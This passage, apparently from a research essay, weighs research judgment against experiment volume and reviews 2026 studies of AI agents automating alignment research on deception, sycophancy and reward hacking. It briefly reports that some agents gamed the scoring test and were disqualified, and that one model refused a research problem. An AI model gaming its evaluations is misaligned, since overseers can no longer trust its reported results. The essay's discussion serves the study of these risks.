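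Researchers also rarely have to rank all their ideas in advance. They run one experiment, look at the result and choose the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated this skill by having the same AI agent write and run all the code, while human experts or models only chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The best human expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score on seven research problems, though this estimate is rough (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 refused to work on an eighth problem. So when the coding is the same, better choices can help as much as doubling speed.

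Past results seem to improve predictions about which ideas will work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to rank proposed changes to how other models are trained or run. Without records of earlier experiments, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual rankings. With records from the same setting, the average rose to 0.77. In one of the five settings, 34 records were enough to raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. A person running one experiment a night would collect that many in about five weeks.

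This supports Perez's claim that running many experiments makes people better at choosing the next one, at least if people learn from results roughly as models do. The two readings are also less opposed than they look, because the best evidence that judgment can be learned comes from systems that learned it from the results of experiments, and someone has to run many experiments first. Combining judgment with experiments also works. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) improved an AI research agent by having a model choose which candidates to run, and improved it further by adding small pilot experiments before the choice (*AI Research Preference Models*).

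### Success and importance

Even a perfect predictor of experimental results would not settle the dispute over problem selection. A researcher could use it to learn which of two jailbreaking methods succeeds more often, but not whether another jailbreaking method is needed. In the earlier formula, it estimates $p$ but not $V$, the value of solving the problem.

*TASTE* comes closest to measuring judgments of importance, because the researchers scored the problem and the research question as well as the approach. Their recorded discussions show that judging importance is distinct from predicting results. About 23% of the disagreements were over empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and an experiment could settle many of those. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which more experiments would not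 necessarily resolve.

Others have looked for an objective stand-in for importance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which papers will attract citations. But *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points out that citations also depend on how well known the authors and their lab are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares the ideas of AI agents with what human researchers went on to publish. This measures how well the agents anticipate a field's choices, so a valuable direction that nobody took counts as a miss.

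Measures based on citations or popularity are especially doubtful for alignment. If TsviBT is right that the most important problems are hard for others to recognize, the people with the best judgment would score badly on them. A fairer test would have researchers write down now which problems they think matter and why, then check years later what work on those problems changed. Even then, someone would have to estimate what would have happened without that work.

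## What changes when AI agents run the experiments

A commenter on Perez's 2024 post asked whether its tips still hold now that anyone with an AI agent can quickly turn an idea into a batch of experiments. The commenter suspected that getting ideas to work quickly matters less than it did, and that the hard part is now keeping a project on course and understanding the results. If so, much of the advice needs revising, because Perez gives implementation speed alone 45% of the weight.

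If AI agents make experiments easy to run, there is a case for two opposite predictions. Judgment could become the scarce skill, because everyone can run experiments and few people know which are worth running. Or testing many ideas could replace judgment, since someone who can test two hundred has little need to know beforehand which is best.

The earlier formula suggests that both could be right, about different kinds of judgment. A researcher whose ideas work 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, and one whose ideas work 0.5% of the time has almost the same chance, 63%, in two hundred. So volume can make up for being bad at picking ideas. But if the better researcher also makes two hundred attempts, she is almost certain to succeed, and the expected value of her work is close to $V$, the worth of the problem. More attempts would then add almost nothing,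 and she can only do much better by choosing a better problem. This assumes that she can recognize a success, which gets harder as the number of attempts grows.

### How much of the work agents do

Agents already do a good deal of the execution at the leading AI companies. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

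Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of that work. That figure covers AI research in general, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower.

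Agents do much less of the work of deciding what to pursue. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

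This fits the first prediction, but the planning figure is weak evidence. It measures the amount of text, and a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves even if agents could do it well. Testing whether running more experiments can replace judgment requires giving agents a problem and letting them choose their own ideas.

### Nine agents on one problem

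Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026. Their problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, training a stronger model on a weaker model's feedback. It is a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model trains on those labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

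The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Let $W$ be the weak teacher's accuracy, $S$ the accuracy of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and $C$ the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S-W}{C-W}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches its full potential. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model's full potential is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

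The models were small, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each in its own workspace. They shared findings on a forum, and a server scored their submissions. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97.

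The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The humans tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked more than the 336 hours that two people could put in during a week if they never slept. But the agents closed nearly the whole gap for about $18,000, including computing, which is roughly what the human effort would have cost. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later experiment, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800.

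Some details support the second prediction. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so a person confident in their taste might have ruled those directions out. In development runs, having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled were ineffective. The agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing. Without one, they ran quick, small tests of an idea's premise and moved to full training only if the premise held up, which is close to what Perez and Steinhardt advise people to do.

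### How far the result carries over

The agents' best method also worked on other data, though less consistently. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but lowered performance on coding.

The team then took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one method, with a simple way of measuring the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. But Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

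Running many experiments also helped less when all nine agents began from the same place. In the main experiment, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Dependent attempts tend to fail together. If each approach has a 50% chance of being hopeless, nine agents on the same approach have a 50% chance of all failing, while nine agents on unrelated approaches have a 99.8% chance that at least one approach can work.

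Some agents also raised their scores by gaming the test, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

Anthropic infers that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. If so, the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluation, or setting up experiments well enough to trust their results. It is reasonable to infer that volume can replace taste in choosing among methods, where the agents could try hundreds of things and see a score for each. But people chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. They also built the test sets and supplied the starting points.

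Without such a score, agents would have to judge the value of their own work, and the *TASTE* results suggest that they are still worse at this than safety researchers.

### Ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up published in August 2026, tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on a more varied set of problems. The agents tried to fix ten known failures of language models, including deception, susceptibility to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The team also rejected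 methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

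For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for a failure they had published on. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas 20%, but this compares the agents' best with the humans' average. According to Anthropic, the agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. The result is better evidence for the value of many attempts with feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

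More surprisingly, human direction didn't help. The team started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either, and the variety of ideas the agents explored was unrelated to their progress. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points mattered a lot.

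This is probably because the agents in August could draw on a large body of published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. So the agents could work without a researcher advising them during the experiments, but they benefited from earlier researchers' judgment about which approaches to these failures were promising. Agents get much less of this help on a problem that few people have studied.

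The follow-up also made some progress on production models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so the result doesn't show that its training would match Anthropic's on other failures.

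### When more attempts stop helping

The second prediction also requires that an agent keep finding better ideas as it makes more attempts. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two problems outside alignment: improving a standard method for training a small model to solve math problems, and training a small language model to a fixed level of performance in less time. In each round, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, wrote the code for them, and saw the results. It then proposed variations on the successful ideas along with entirely new ones.

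| | Standard method | Best from search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on math problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Much of the difference between the two rows comes from the human figures. The first is from a Stanford course assignment, and the second is from a public leaderboard where people compete to set speed records. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, raises the same concern about research benchmarks in general: agents may do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimized heavily.

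With the same number of ideas, a search that used results from earlier rounds did much better than one that drew all its ideas independently. This is the effect Perez describes, in which each experiment improves the choice of the next. But of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on. The other two soon stopped, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 finding the 69.4% solution in the second round. These models are a year old, and newer ones may take longer to run out of ideas.

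Training a model to propose higher-scoring ideas had a similar problem. When Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the experimental result as the reward, the average idea improved but the best one didn't, because the model learned to repeat safe suggestions. On the training-time problem, two simple changes went from 51 of 128 proposals at the start to 119 at the end. In research, one excellent idea is usually worth more than a hundred decent ones, so the reward shouldn't be for a high success rate.

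### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Running more experiments makes it easier to be fooled by the best result. If 150 methods are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will overstate the method's true quality by about five points. A researcher who tries five ideas has a much smaller problem, and she can look closely at each. Someone supervising hundreds of attempts needs fresh test data and a way to decide which results to examine closely.

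The researcher also needs to measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimized for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalize. People had chosen the benchmarks for each failure, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. This work is slow and requires judgment about what deception or sycophancy consists of. Agents can't optimize against a failure that nobody has learned to measure. If Dai is right that the obscure problems are the more important ones, faster execution could make the imbalance worse by speeding up work on the familiar ones.

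Some evaluations will also still take a lot of time and compute. The agents in August could try so many ideas because each took only half an hour of training on one processor. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Researchers could then test only a few ideas, so choosing them well would matter as much as it did before agents.

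Alignment researchers disagree about how serious the evaluation problem is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so people may miss the agents' mistakes. *Alignment is not solved*, a post from the newsletter of Jan Leike, who also worked on the April study, is more optimistic. It argues that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their own field.

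The April study gives Leike's view some support, since the team spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But those methods were scored, which made them easier to check. A claim that a model has no hidden goals, for example, is harder to check because an expert may find a subtly wrong argument as convincing as a correct one.

If evaluation is the bottleneck, agents have made only part of execution easier. Coding and running experiments now take researchers much less work, but execution also includes getting a result people can trust. A researcher who used to spend most of her week writing code can now spend it designing tests and checking surprising results. Wen and colleagues want to go further and hand well-specified problems to agents entirely, so that people have more time for the vaguer, riskier problems that most need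 human judgment.
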